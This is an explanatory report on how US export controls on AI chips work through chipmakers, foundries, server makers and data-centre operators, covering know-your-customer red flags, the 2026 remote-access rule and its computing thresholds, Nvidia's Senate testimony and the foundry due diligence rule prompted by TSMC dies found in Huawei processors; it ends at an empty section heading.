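# Chipmakers and Foundries as Enforcers After AI Chips Are Sold

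## Who makes, sells and runs AI chips, and what export law covers

An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor that does a great many simple calculations at once, which is most of what training or running an AI model involves. The American companies Nvidia and AMD design the best-known ones, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export rules, built on those restrictions in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

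Companies handle the chips, not BIS, so the rules work largely through what those companies ask, record and refuse. The main worry is diversion, the movement of a lawfully sold chip to a user, place or use that the export rules forbid. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced questions about the smuggling of American chips into China when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Some people also want these companies to help enforce safety rules on AI developers. Both kinds of enforcement depend a good deal on which company has the chip at a given moment, and on what that company can see and do.

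### From the design to the rented hour

Nvidia owns the designs of its accelerators but has no chip factory, and AMD works in much the same way. Nvidia sends its designs to a foundry, such as TSMC, which makes chips to other companies' designs. US rules call a foundry a front-end fabricator. Contracts settle who owns the silicon while TSMC works on it, but TSMC has physical possession of it. TSMC also knows who ordered the chips and where they go next, and it can decline the order or hold the shipment.

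A foundry has little to find out about a customer as well known as Nvidia. It is harder to vet an obscure designer that understates what its chip can do or hides whom the chip is for. Fang-Wei Lin, a former TSMC lawyer, and Barath Harithas discuss this problem in *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. TSMC-made chips had reached the Chinese company Huawei, and Lin and Harithas take this as a sign of how shell companies and intermediary design firms can get around the controls. BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule on how foundries must vet designers.

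The next step is packaging, in which a company mounts the bare chip on a base, joins it to high-speed memory and tests it. TSMC does some of this itself, and some goes to an outsourced semiconductor assembly and test company, or OSAT. An OSAT usually doesn't own the goods it works on, but it knows who sent them and where they are going, and it too can refuse to release them. Refusal matters most at these early stages because the customer has few alternatives. Only a handful of companies can make such chips, and ABC News reports that packaging capacity and memory are also scarce.

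Nvidia then has a finished product to sell, often to a server maker such as Dell or Super Micro, which builds it into a machine with ordinary processors, networking and cooling. Nvidia gives up ownership at this sale. For a large order, it may well know which data centre the machines are meant for, but the server maker now chooses the next holder. The machines may also pass through a distributor or reseller on the way to the data centre, and each one adds a buyer Nvidia has not dealt with. Exporters generally cannot see whether their customer passes the chips on again, according to a CSIS paper on the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that BIS never enforced and has now rescinded. The point about visibility still holds without the rule.

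The data-centre operator comes last in the supply chain. It may be one of the big cloud companies or a neocloud, a smaller company whose main business is renting out AI chips. The operator usually owns the servers, and its customers rent computing time on them over a network and may never learn where the chips are. Nvidia is not a party to the rental contract. The operator knows who holds the account and can close it, although the account holder may be buying on someone else's behalf.

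Whichever company holds the chip can therefore refuse to sell it to the next buyer. After the sale, it can influence anyone further down the chain only indirectly, such as by getting a promise from its buyer or threatening not to sell again.

### How American law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), administered by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), can cover a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships to Malaysia, even if it never enters the United States. Under *Part 734* of the regulations, American-origin goods remain subject to the EAR wherever they are. Foreign goods are also covered if they contain more than a certain share of controlled American content, in most cases 25 per cent by value, or 10 per cent for the most restricted destinations.

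The most important provision for AI chips is the advanced computing foreign direct product rule. It covers a listed type of chip if the chip is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant where an essential piece of equipment, including testing equipment, is such a product. The leading foundries all depend on American tools, so the rule covers almost every chip of a listed type. It applies to chips bound for anywhere in the world, and BIS kept that scope when it rewrote much else in November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

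Whether a shipment that falls under the EAR needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the use. A licence is BIS's permission for a particular export or other regulated activity. If BIS requires one, the exporter must get it unless a standing exception applies.

A licence can come with demanding terms. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption that BIS would refuse certain chip sales to China with case-by-case review. The change covers Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, among others. Under its terms, a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments of that product for use in the United States. The recipient must also run know-your-customer checks, which establish who its customers are and what they will do with the goods,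 to prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely.

US export rules for AI chips depend partly on Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo. China is on the list, along with 21 other countries as of January 2025, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The chip rules treat Macau the same way. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that an exporter also needs a licence to supply a firm located elsewhere if its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau.

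The Entity List is narrower and names particular foreign companies and people. Under a 2018 statute, the government can list foreign persons it judges a threat to national security or foreign policy and restrict what anyone may send them. The Bureau of Industry and Security has also written a rule that would automatically extend the list to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) puts that rule on hold until 10 January 2027.

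The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates reexports and in-country transfers as well as the first shipment, because a buyer in a permitted country could otherwise send a chip on the next day. BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines a reexport of goods as a shipment from one foreign country to another. *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines an in-country transfer as a change of end user or end use within the same foreign country, so a chip can be transferred without being moved.

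Many of the duties apply only to someone with "knowledge", which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines broadly to include awareness that something is highly probable. BIS can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of them, so a seller is not protected by deliberately not asking. But a seller that asks properly, hears a plausible lie and has no reason to doubt it has not broken a rule that depends on knowledge. This is one reason chips can be diverted without any company early in the supply chain doing wrong.

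### Renting comes under the rules

For a long time the law followed the hardware and largely ignored its use from a distance. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, as the law firm Wiley Rein recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). On that reading a Chinese company could rent, in a third country, chips that nobody could have shipped to it without a licence. (In the new rule BIS makes assertions about the legality of some earlier arrangements that Morrison Foerster calls contestable.)

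The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, narrows that gap. It calls AI chips "Super Intelligence" or "SI" chips, following a presidential order that replaced the term AI. An exporter now needs a licence if it has knowledge that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide a significant volume of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt. The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a raised risk of diversion. American-owned recipients are excluded from this requirement if the exporter files reports.

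The threshold for "significant" is 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), whether in one data centre or several that work as a linked whole. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second scores 16,000, and it scores the same if it performs half as many operations at 16 bits. Perkins Coie equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or 15,800 each, which puts the threshold at about 760 chips, a small installation by industry standards.

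BIS expects chip exporters to investigate their customers before the sale, but it places the duty to get a licence for a later transfer on the party that controls the chip. If an operator buys its chips for permitted customers and a year later starts to serve a Chinese company above the threshold, the owner or operator of the data centre, or whoever else makes the transfer, must get the licence.

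### Refusing, detecting, reporting and stopping

An enforcer can refuse a sale, detect a breach, report it, or stop the chip from working. People arguing about what Nvidia "could do" about smuggling often fail to distinguish between these actions, and a chipmaker is much better placed to take some of them than others.

A chipmaker is fully able to refuse a sale today, and existing law relies most heavily on such refusals. But it can refuse to sell a chip only before the sale. If it later learns of a diversion, it can turn down the next order or withhold support, which may hurt the buyer, but the chips already installed can keep running.

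A chipmaker can detect only some breaches. Orders out of proportion to a buyer's business, or a support request from an unexpected place, may suggest a breach, and the chipmaker can ask to inspect. But it doesn't routinely see resales further down the chain or who is renting from the final owner.

Reporting needs no special technology, but a company can report only what it has found, and it may lose a customer by reporting. A report may also raise questions about what the company knew at the time of the sale, which are uncomfortable because the legal definition of knowledge is broad.

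Of all the enforcement tasks, a chipmaker can help least with stopping a chip's use. After an outright sale the buyer owns the chip, and the licensing rules govern its transfer but don't oblige its maker to switch it off. The operator can cut the power or close an account. But *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 2026) reports that, under BIS's May 2026 guidance, genuine data-centre operators that otherwise follow the rules need not stop using or servicing chips they already have until BIS tells them otherwise. A chipmaker could stop a chip itself only if the chip, or software the chip needs, let the maker do so remotely, and Nvidia opposes any requirement to build in that ability.

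### Forbidden users and unsafe developers

All these rules aim to keep computing power away from particular foreign users. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the November rule on national security and foreign policy grounds, citing the use of advanced models for weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Proposals to enlist chipmakers in AI safety aim instead to enforce rules about how developers build or test their models. A supplier would refuse chips to a developer that broke such a rule, or perhaps disable the chips it already has.

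Suppliers might use the same tools to enforce export and safety rules, but they would need different information. An export check establishes who the customer is, who owns it and how much computing power it will get. A safety check would have to establish what the customer is doing with that power, such as whether it tested a model before release. A company that sold the hardware two or three transactions ago has no ordinary way of finding that out. Jurisdiction is also a problem, because BIS licenses exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries. An American developer that buys chips for a data centre in Texas and trains its models there has exported no chips, so the government cannot use an export licence to influence that developer's safety practices.

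No law in force appears to require chipmakers to enforce AI safety rules. Export licensing depends on the item, the destination, the user and the use, and BIS has not made compliance with AI safety rules a licensing test. Laws written for AI generally place duties on others. The European Union's AI Act, for example, regulates those who supply or deploy AI systems and those who supply general-purpose models, but does not require makers of the underlying chips to police them. BIS could conceivably write a safety condition into a licence for a foreign data centre, much as it already requires customer checks on recipients in China. Reaching developers in the United States would require either a different legal power or safety terms in chipmakers' own sales contracts.

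## What a seller must check before it exports a chip

A chipmaker can most easily keep a chip from a forbidden user before the sale, so the checks it must make beforehand matter a good deal. The Bureau of Industry and Security sets out the general procedure for exporters of all kinds of goods in its "Know Your Customer" guidance, which is in *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, an annex to the export regulations. The guidance does not change the regulations, but it explains how a company should behave when many of its duties depend on what it knows.

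Those duties fall on whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips, which is often a server maker rather than Nvidia. Nvidia still has some responsibility when it sells to a server maker in Texas, because the regulations also forbid a company to proceed with a transaction, even a domestic sale, if it knows that a violation has occurred or is about to occur.

### From the first screening to the decision

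The seller first identifies everyone in the deal: the buyer, any agent or freight forwarder, the company that will receive the goods and the end user. It then checks their names against the government's lists of restricted parties, including the Entity List. For AI chips, the seller also has to trace ownership, because it needs a licence to supply a Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company even if that subsidiary is on no list.

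Next, the seller looks for red flags. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) defines these as circumstances suggesting that an export may be going to an improper user, use or destination. The older examples in the guidance are unusual commercial behavior, such as a customer ordering goods that don't fit its business or turning down routine installation, training or maintenance.

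Under BIS's general guidance, a seller may rely on what the customer tells it unless there is a red flag or a specific rule requires the seller to check. Once there is a red flag, the seller must inquire into the end use, the end user and the destination, and it can no longer simply repeat the customer's account in its export documents.

After the inquiry, the seller weighs all the information again. If the red flag has an innocent explanation, the seller may ship. If it has none and the seller ships anyway, BIS may later conclude that the seller knew of the violation. A seller that still has doubts should either drop the deal or submit the facts to BIS, usually in a licence application, and wait for an answer.

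Suppose a new cloud company in Seoul orders 1,000 accelerators and gives a freight forwarder's warehouse as the delivery address. None of the names is on a restricted-party list, but the address is a red flag, so the seller asks where the accelerators will run. The company names a data centre near Busan and provides its own ownership records and the names of its main clients. The data centre's operator confirms the lease and the power supply, so the seller can reasonably ship. If the company instead replies that the location is confidential, the red flag remains.

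### Why a seller cannot protect itself by not asking

BIS warns sellers against "self-blinding", its term for asking fewer questions to protect themselves. A company may not, for example, tell its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing what they will do with the goods. BIS would usually treat such a policy as an aggravating factor in an enforcement case. It can also attribute an employee's knowledge to the company, so a salesperson who hears something worrying and tells nobody may still expose the firm to liability. BIS therefore advises companies to have a procedure for raising doubts with senior staff.

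The legal definition of knowledge also covers what will probably happen, as the law firm MassPoint PLLC notes in advice to banks that finance exports. This matters because diversion usually happens after the sale. A seller that thinks its buyer will very probably pass the chips to a Chinese company next spring already has knowledge when it sells them. A written promise from the buyer doesn't change this if the seller has reason to think the promise is false.

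Whether a seller has broken a knowledge-based rule depends on what it knew, or avoided knowing, at the time of the transaction. It has not broken the rule just because the chips turn up in Shenzhen months later. But that discovery affects everything the seller does afterwards, including how it handles the buyer's next order and any request to repair the diverted machines.

Some rules apply regardless of what the exporter knows or believes about the buyer. If a chip needs a licence for a particular country, an exporter that ships it there without one is in breach. A country-based requirement therefore shifts some of the judgement from the seller to BIS, which can examine the deal before the chips leave.

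### Red flags for chips and for data centres

BIS added eight red flags to its guidance in December 2024, most of them about the equipment used to make chips. One example is a plant that makes only older chips but orders machines designed for advanced ones. Another is a distributor with no factory that orders equipment suppliers normally tailor to a particular plant. BIS also tells sellers to be suspicious of a new customer whose senior managers or technical leaders overlap with those of a company on the Entity List. Shared management would be an equally strong warning sign in a buyer of AI chips, because the people who run a listed company can set up a new company that BIS has not yet listed.

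The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 2025) deals directly with AI chips and lists eleven red flags. Some concern the buyer's history. One is a customer that received no advanced chips before the controls began in October 2022, and another is a customer whose purchases have risen sharply since then. Such a customer may exist, or have grown, to supply people who can no longer buy the chips themselves.

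Several other warning signs concern the buyer's identity, address or website. The buyer may have almost no presence online, or the English version of its website may differ in worrying ways from the version in another language. It may order more chips than any individual would use but give a residential address. The supposed end user may be a law office, a virtual office or a shipping company, or may share an address with a party on a restricted list. BIS also wants sellers to notice when the recipient is a freight forwarder, bank or mail centre, which would not normally need a large number of AI chips.

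The remaining red flags concern where the chips will run and for whom. A sale raises a flag if the seller does not know the address where the chips will be installed, or cannot determine where the buyer's ultimate parent is headquartered. It also raises one if a data centre cannot confirm that it has the electricity, cooling and floor space for the servers it has ordered. This is a good test because a company that intends to resell servers has little reason to build a facility for them. A cloud provider raises a flag if it cannot affirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

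Many honest companies would raise at least one of these flags. The boom in renting out AI chips came after October 2022, so a genuine neocloud may well have bought no advanced chips before then. *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*, an unofficial transcript by Decoding Fox News (2026), has Huang telling senators about a dinner that Nvidia held for new cloud customers in Southeast Asia in late 2023, where almost all of the executives came from young companies. A seller that refused every such buyer would lose much of a legitimate market. This is why a red flag obliges the seller to ask questions but not necessarily to refuse the sale. It is also why a seller can get used to explaining red flags away.

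The 2025 guidance goes further than the general guidance by listing checks that BIS expects sellers to make on new customers and cloud providers even when there is no red flag. Sellers should check when the customer was incorporated, who owns it and whether its business fits the order. They should tell the customer before doing business that the chips are subject to US export rules. They should also obtain a certificate naming all the parties, the end user and the intended use.

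For a data centre, BIS also wants a written statement that the end user has authority to operate there and that the site can run the type of server ordered. It recommends that suppliers visit the site or have an independent auditor confirm the statement. Sites that can run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips deserve extra scrutiny because they could be used to train large models for companies in countries of concern.

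The documents BIS issued in May 2025 are not binding in the way a regulation is, but a company would be unwise to ignore them. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* argues that they effectively imposed a knowledge requirement on the industry and raised the due diligence BIS expects. Once BIS has published a list of warning signs, an exporter that missed several of them will struggle to argue that nothing seemed unusual.

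### Licences by country and by customer

Until November 2026, a seller could often ship AI chips to Southeast Asia relying on its own checks. After BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, exporters could sell to many countries without a licence, as the law firm Miller Chevalier explains. The strict controls covered Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which include countries that raise national-security or missile-proliferation concerns or are under arms embargoes. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil were in none of these groups.

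The interim final rule of 19 November 2026 requires a licence for all five countries, and the Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status under US export controls for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule. These threats give governments in the region their own reason to watch what happens to the chips.

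The exclusion for companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent lets an American cloud company equip its data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor without a country licence, as long as the exporter files the required reports, while a Malaysian competitor would need the licence. BIS presumably expects less diversion from companies whose parents American courts can easily reach, but the exclusion also gives those companies a commercial advantage.

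Section 744.24 sets a separate requirement for data centres anywhere in the world that supply more than 12 million TPP to companies from D:5 countries or Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews applications under it case by case. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

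BIS had already warned exporters in May 2025 that they might need a licence for chips that a cloud provider would use to train models for Chinese companies. But that warning applied when the exporter knew that the models would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, which a seller can rarely establish. Under § 744.24, the exporter needs to know only where the client's headquarters or parent is located and the amount of computing power.

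The two requirements combine as follows for chips above the control level, assuming no party is on a restricted list and the data centre's owner is not itself Chinese.

| Data centre | Who will use the computing power | Does the exporter need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| American-owned, in Malaysia | Clients from permitted countries | No, if it files the reports |
| American-owned, in Malaysia | A Chinese company, above 12 million TPP | Yes, under § 744.24 |
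| Malaysian-owned, in Malaysia | Anyone | Yes, under the country rule |
| Japanese-owned, in Japan | Clients from permitted countries | No |
| Japanese-owned, in Japan | A Chinese company, above 12 million TPP | Yes, under § 744.24 |
| Japanese-owned, in Japan | A Chinese company, below 12 million TPP | Not under § 744.24 |

As the last row shows, BIS has not banned renting to Chinese companies. The law firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes the rule as substantially narrowing BIS's old position on cloud computing without completely reversing it.

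Other parts of the rule close loopholes. A company that knows of a use forbidden by § 744.24 cannot rely on the usual exception for foreign-made goods with little American content, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule applies to covered American chips even when they are built into a foreign-made machine. BIS also changed the conditions under which foundries and packaging companies may ship chips for certain foreign designers.

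Because a change of end use counts as a transfer, the licence requirement can arise long after the original sale, when an operator starts to serve a Chinese company above the threshold. This applies even if the operator bought the machines second-hand and had no part in the original export. The original exporter is not at fault if it did not know of any such plan when it sold the chips. But it must ask about the buyer's plans, because § 744.24 covers what the data centre will do as well as what it already does.

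Operators that were already serving such clients above the threshold before the rule appeared have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. BIS warns that those that continue without one may face future export restrictions, a serious threat to a data centre that needs a new generation of chips every few years.

### How many chips make a "significant volume"

How many chips it takes to reach 12 million TPP depends on the model. Nvidia's specifications for the H100, its leading data-centre chip of 2022 and 2023, give up to 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips some calculations involving zeros. TPP uses the rate without sparsity, which is half as high:

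1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP per H100

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The newer B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second without sparsity:

4,500 × 8 = 36,000 TPP per B200

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 chips

The rule applies above 12 million, a threshold that 758 H100s or 334 B200s would exceed. At eight chips to a server, that is 95 H100 servers or 42 B200 servers. Nvidia rates its own eight-chip H100 server at a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts, so 95 of them would need a little under 1 megawatt, excluding cooling. In 2025, BIS recommended extra scrutiny for data centres starting at about ten times that size. A seller that concentrated on very large sites would therefore miss many of the deals that now need a licence.

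The threshold is a fixed amount of computing power, so it takes fewer chips to reach it with each faster generation. Only the computing power that goes to restricted clients counts towards it. A data centre with 50,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to a Chinese company and stay below the threshold, while a centre with 800 chips could exceed it by renting all of them to such a client. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up power across linked data centres to be key subjects of public comments, which BIS is accepting until 19 January 2027.

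The exporter can count the chips it ships, but the total also depends on how many the operator already owns and how much of that capacity it rents to each client. The exporter will have to get those figures from the operator. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia has told its customers they could face lawsuits under the rule for serving Chinese clients. The warning may make operators more careful, and it makes it harder for them to claim later that they did not know the rule.

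### What Nvidia and AMD say they do

Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia has a global team that evaluates potential sales, investigates buyers and looks for red flags (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). The company has also created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board has set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls. The chief security officer will report directly to Huang. Nvidia has developed software, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect smuggling after delivery.

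These measures address a weakness in compliance work, where the people who find a problem may lack the authority to stop a profitable sale. But several of the measures are new, and Huang's statement gives no figures for how many orders the team has refused or how often it has inspected a buyer's site, so it is hard to judge how strict the checks are. Nvidia does appear to refuse some customers. When Senator Ruben Gallego told Huang that Nvidia had placed the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed on a "no-sell list", Huang did not dispute it but said the reason was not Megaspeed's ownership.

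A seller that checks the company paying for its chips may still learn nothing about where they will run. According to Nvidia's annual report for the year to January 2025, customers billed in Singapore accounted for 18 per cent of revenue, but goods shipped there accounted for less than 2 per cent. Nvidia explained that customers use Singapore to centralise their invoicing, which is a common and lawful arrangement.

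AMD appears to have published less about its checks on buyers. In its annual report for 2024, it warns investors that some of its products leave authorised distribution channels and reach a "gray market", where it cannot see the inventory. AMD describes this mainly as a commercial problem, since discounted products compete with its own sales and make demand harder to forecast. That gives it a business reason to track its products through distributors.

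### Did Nvidia have to know its buyers' buyers?

At the December hearing, Senator Andy Kim asked Huang about companies that rent out Nvidia's chips, possibly to clients with links to China's military. Huang replied that the difficulty was that "they're not my customers" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He believed chips were being diverted further down the supply chain, after computer makers had built them into systems for data centres and cloud providers. He also said in his written statement that no company could stop smuggling on its own.

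In *Why Nvidia Had to Know Who Was Buying Its Chips*, Geraghty (2026) argues that the law requires exporters to investigate potential customers, verify what they are told and stay out of suspicious deals. He argues that they cannot sell to just anyone and then ignore it when the chips are diverted. He was replying to some of Huang's supporters, who had concluded that Nvidia could not have known where its chips were going.

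Geraghty is right that a seller has to investigate, but his argument is strongest for Nvidia's direct customers. Under the general guidance, a seller that has encountered no red flags may accept what its customer says about the next buyer. If a server maker gave Nvidia a false but convincing account of where its machines were going, that alone would not put Nvidia in breach. Nvidia would be in a much weaker position if it had seen warning signs and failed to investigate them.

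Huang's answer is weaker on cloud companies, because exporters are now expected to look into a cloud company's clients, even though they may find it difficult to identify them. Since May 2025, BIS has told sellers to find out about the end user and to treat it as a red flag if a cloud provider cannot affirm that its users are not headquartered in China. BIS's warning about military intelligence that same month covered cases much like the one Kim described. Since 19 November 2026, the rule has also required chip exporters to do "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking for indirect ownership or control from D:5 countries or Macau.

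Whether Nvidia broke the law on any past sale depends on what its staff knew at the time. Huang testified that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them or would divert them, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting them. A Justice Department official told Newsweek on the day of the hearing that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. But Huang also said Nvidia was still investigating companies linked to Megaspeed, including affiliates it had learned about only from recent press reports. That suggests Nvidia's ownership checks missed some companies linked to a customer it had dealt with since 2023, although it does not show that anyone at Nvidia ignored a warning.

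## How foundries must vet the companies whose chips they make

A company that cannot buy restricted AI chips may try to have its own made by sending a design to a foundry. No seller of finished chips is involved, so the order may go through if the foundry does not realise what the chip is or whom it is for. Huawei appears to have obtained parts for its AI processors from TSMC in this way. BIS wrote its rule for foundries soon after the case came to light.

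### The TSMC dies in Huawei's processors

TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020, when tighter American restrictions on Huawei took effect. In October 2024, TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart, opened one of Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors and found a TSMC die, the piece of silicon that is cut from a wafer and packaged to make a chip. TechInsights told TSMC, which told the US Commerce Department.

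Reuters reported that month that TSMC had also suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. In November 2024, according to Reuters, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop supplying Chinese customers with certain advanced chips of the kind used for AI. BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025, along with 15 other companies.

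Estimates of the number of dies vary. CSIS put it at more than two million in March 2025. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly three million chips matching Sophgo's design. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, wrote only of "millions" in an August 2026 letter quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. These are counts of dies, not processors. Huawei's later Ascend 910C contains two dies, so two million dies would make at most a million of those processors, and fewer after losses in packaging.

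Reuters reported in April 2025 that the American inquiry could end in a fine of $1 billion or more, because the law allows a penalty of up to twice the value of the transactions. TSMC said it was cooperating. As of early December 2026, neither BIS nor TSMC appears to have announced a fine, a settlement or the end of the inquiry, so it is still unclear whether TSMC broke the law or was simply deceived.

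### When a foundry must presume that it is making an AI chip

In October 2023, BIS had already told foundries to treat it as a red flag if a product would contain more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that powerful AI chips need. BIS (2025) later concluded that this guidance was not enough. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could still exceed the performance limits, and a customer could order a die just under the limit and have another company package it into something more powerful.

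BIS notes that a contract may forbid a foundry to analyse a customer's design file, and that the chip's performance can be hard to judge even from the file. The agency therefore looked for facts that a customer would find harder to misstate. A foundry always knows which manufacturing process it is using, and it can work with the company that packages the chip to determine the number of transistors.

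The result was the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which BIS published on 16 January 2025 and companies had to follow from 31 January. Under the rule, a foundry or OSAT must presume that a chip it wants to export is a controlled AI chip for data centres if it is a logic chip made on the 16/14-nanometre node or a more advanced one, or if it has non-planar transistors. A node is a generation of manufacturing process, and smaller numbers mean more densely packed transistors. Non-planar transistors rise above the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat. The presumption also covers many chips that have nothing to do with data centres, including the processors in most recent smartphones.

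The foundry can overcome the presumption in any one of three ways:

- The chip's designer has approved or authorized status.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries of Group D:5, and attests that the finished package is below a transistor limit.
- An OSAT on BIS's approved list packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

If none of these applies, the foundry must treat the chip as a controlled AI chip, whatever the customer says. The transistor limits BIS set in January 2025 depend on the year of export and on whether the package contains HBM.

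| Year of export | Package with HBM | Package without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | Below 30 billion | Below 30 billion |
| 2027 | Below 30 billion | Below 35 billion |
| 2029 and later | Below 30 billion | Below 40 billion |

BIS gives no separate figure for 2028 in its explanation of the rule. The limits for packages without HBM rise over time, presumably because ordinary chips gain transistors with each generation and BIS did not want the rule to cover more of them every year.

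Nobody has to count transistors one by one. The foundry multiplies the area of the die by the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre, and then adds up the dies in the package. For a process that fits 100 million transistors into a square millimetre and a die of 250 square millimetres, the sum is:

100 million × 250 = 25 billion transistors

A package with one such die is under the limit, but a second die brings it to 50 billion transistors, which is well over. BIS therefore wants whoever does the packaging to make the attestation. The foundry can also make the estimate without opening the design file. But few designs pack transistors as tightly as the process allows, so the estimate will tend to be too high and may put a few chips over the limit when their true count is below it.

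### Approved and authorized designers

Approved designers are companies that BIS and other American agencies have vetted. The first list had 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm, Google's parent Alphabet and the Taiwanese designer MediaTek. Approval only allows the foundry to rely on the designer's own statement of what a chip can do. Export controls still apply, so a die for one of Nvidia's most powerful accelerators remains a controlled item.

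Other designers can apply to join the list. The agencies consider, among other things, an applicant's record of complying with US controls, its ability to prevent diversion, its relationships with other companies, and the export controls of its home country. They may want to inspect its premises before approving it, and they can later suspend or revoke the approval. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, such as China, cannot apply, however good its record. BIS reasons that such a company could come under heavy pressure to give a foundry false information.

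Authorized status is a lighter, temporary arrangement. It is open to designers headquartered in Taiwan or in Country Groups A:1 and A:5, which consist largely of American allies and partners in export control. Neither the designer nor its ultimate parent may be located in Macau or a D:5 country, and the designer must agree to give the foundry information to pass on to BIS. No agency vets the designer beforehand. BIS calculated that Taiwan and the A:1 and A:5 countries account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue, so most business could continue without a licence.

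BIS planned to narrow this arrangement after 13 April 2026. From then on, a designer would count as authorized only if it had applied for approved status, and only for 180 days after applying. Six days before that deadline, BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it to 31 December 2026 to give companies more time to apply and the agency more time to process applications. BIS expected the extension to bring in 75 more requests and 20 more approved designers.

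A designer that applies on the last day would keep its authorized status until 29 June 2027. If the agencies have not decided by then, its foundry would have to rely on a transistor count or obtain a licence. A small German or Taiwanese designer could therefore lose its easiest route just because the agencies were slow.

The foundry completes a vetting form for each authorized designer. The questions check whether the designer is a genuine business, whether it or anyone else in the deal matches a name on the government's combined list of restricted parties, and whether there are general warning signs, such as a freight forwarder named as the final destination or a party that seems to be paying too much. Any "yes" answer the foundry cannot explain is a red flag, which it must investigate before going ahead, as any exporter must.

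The foundry sends the form to BIS with a quarterly report that gives the designer's name, address and contact person, and the products and quantities sold. BIS put this duty on foundries because very few companies can make such chips, while many more design and package them. The reporting quarters end on the last days of January, April, July and October, and the foundry has about a month after each to file, so a die shipped on 1 February need not appear in a report until 31 May. By then it could be inside a server, so the reports are better for revealing a pattern of orders than for stopping a particular shipment.

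### An honest order and a suspicious one

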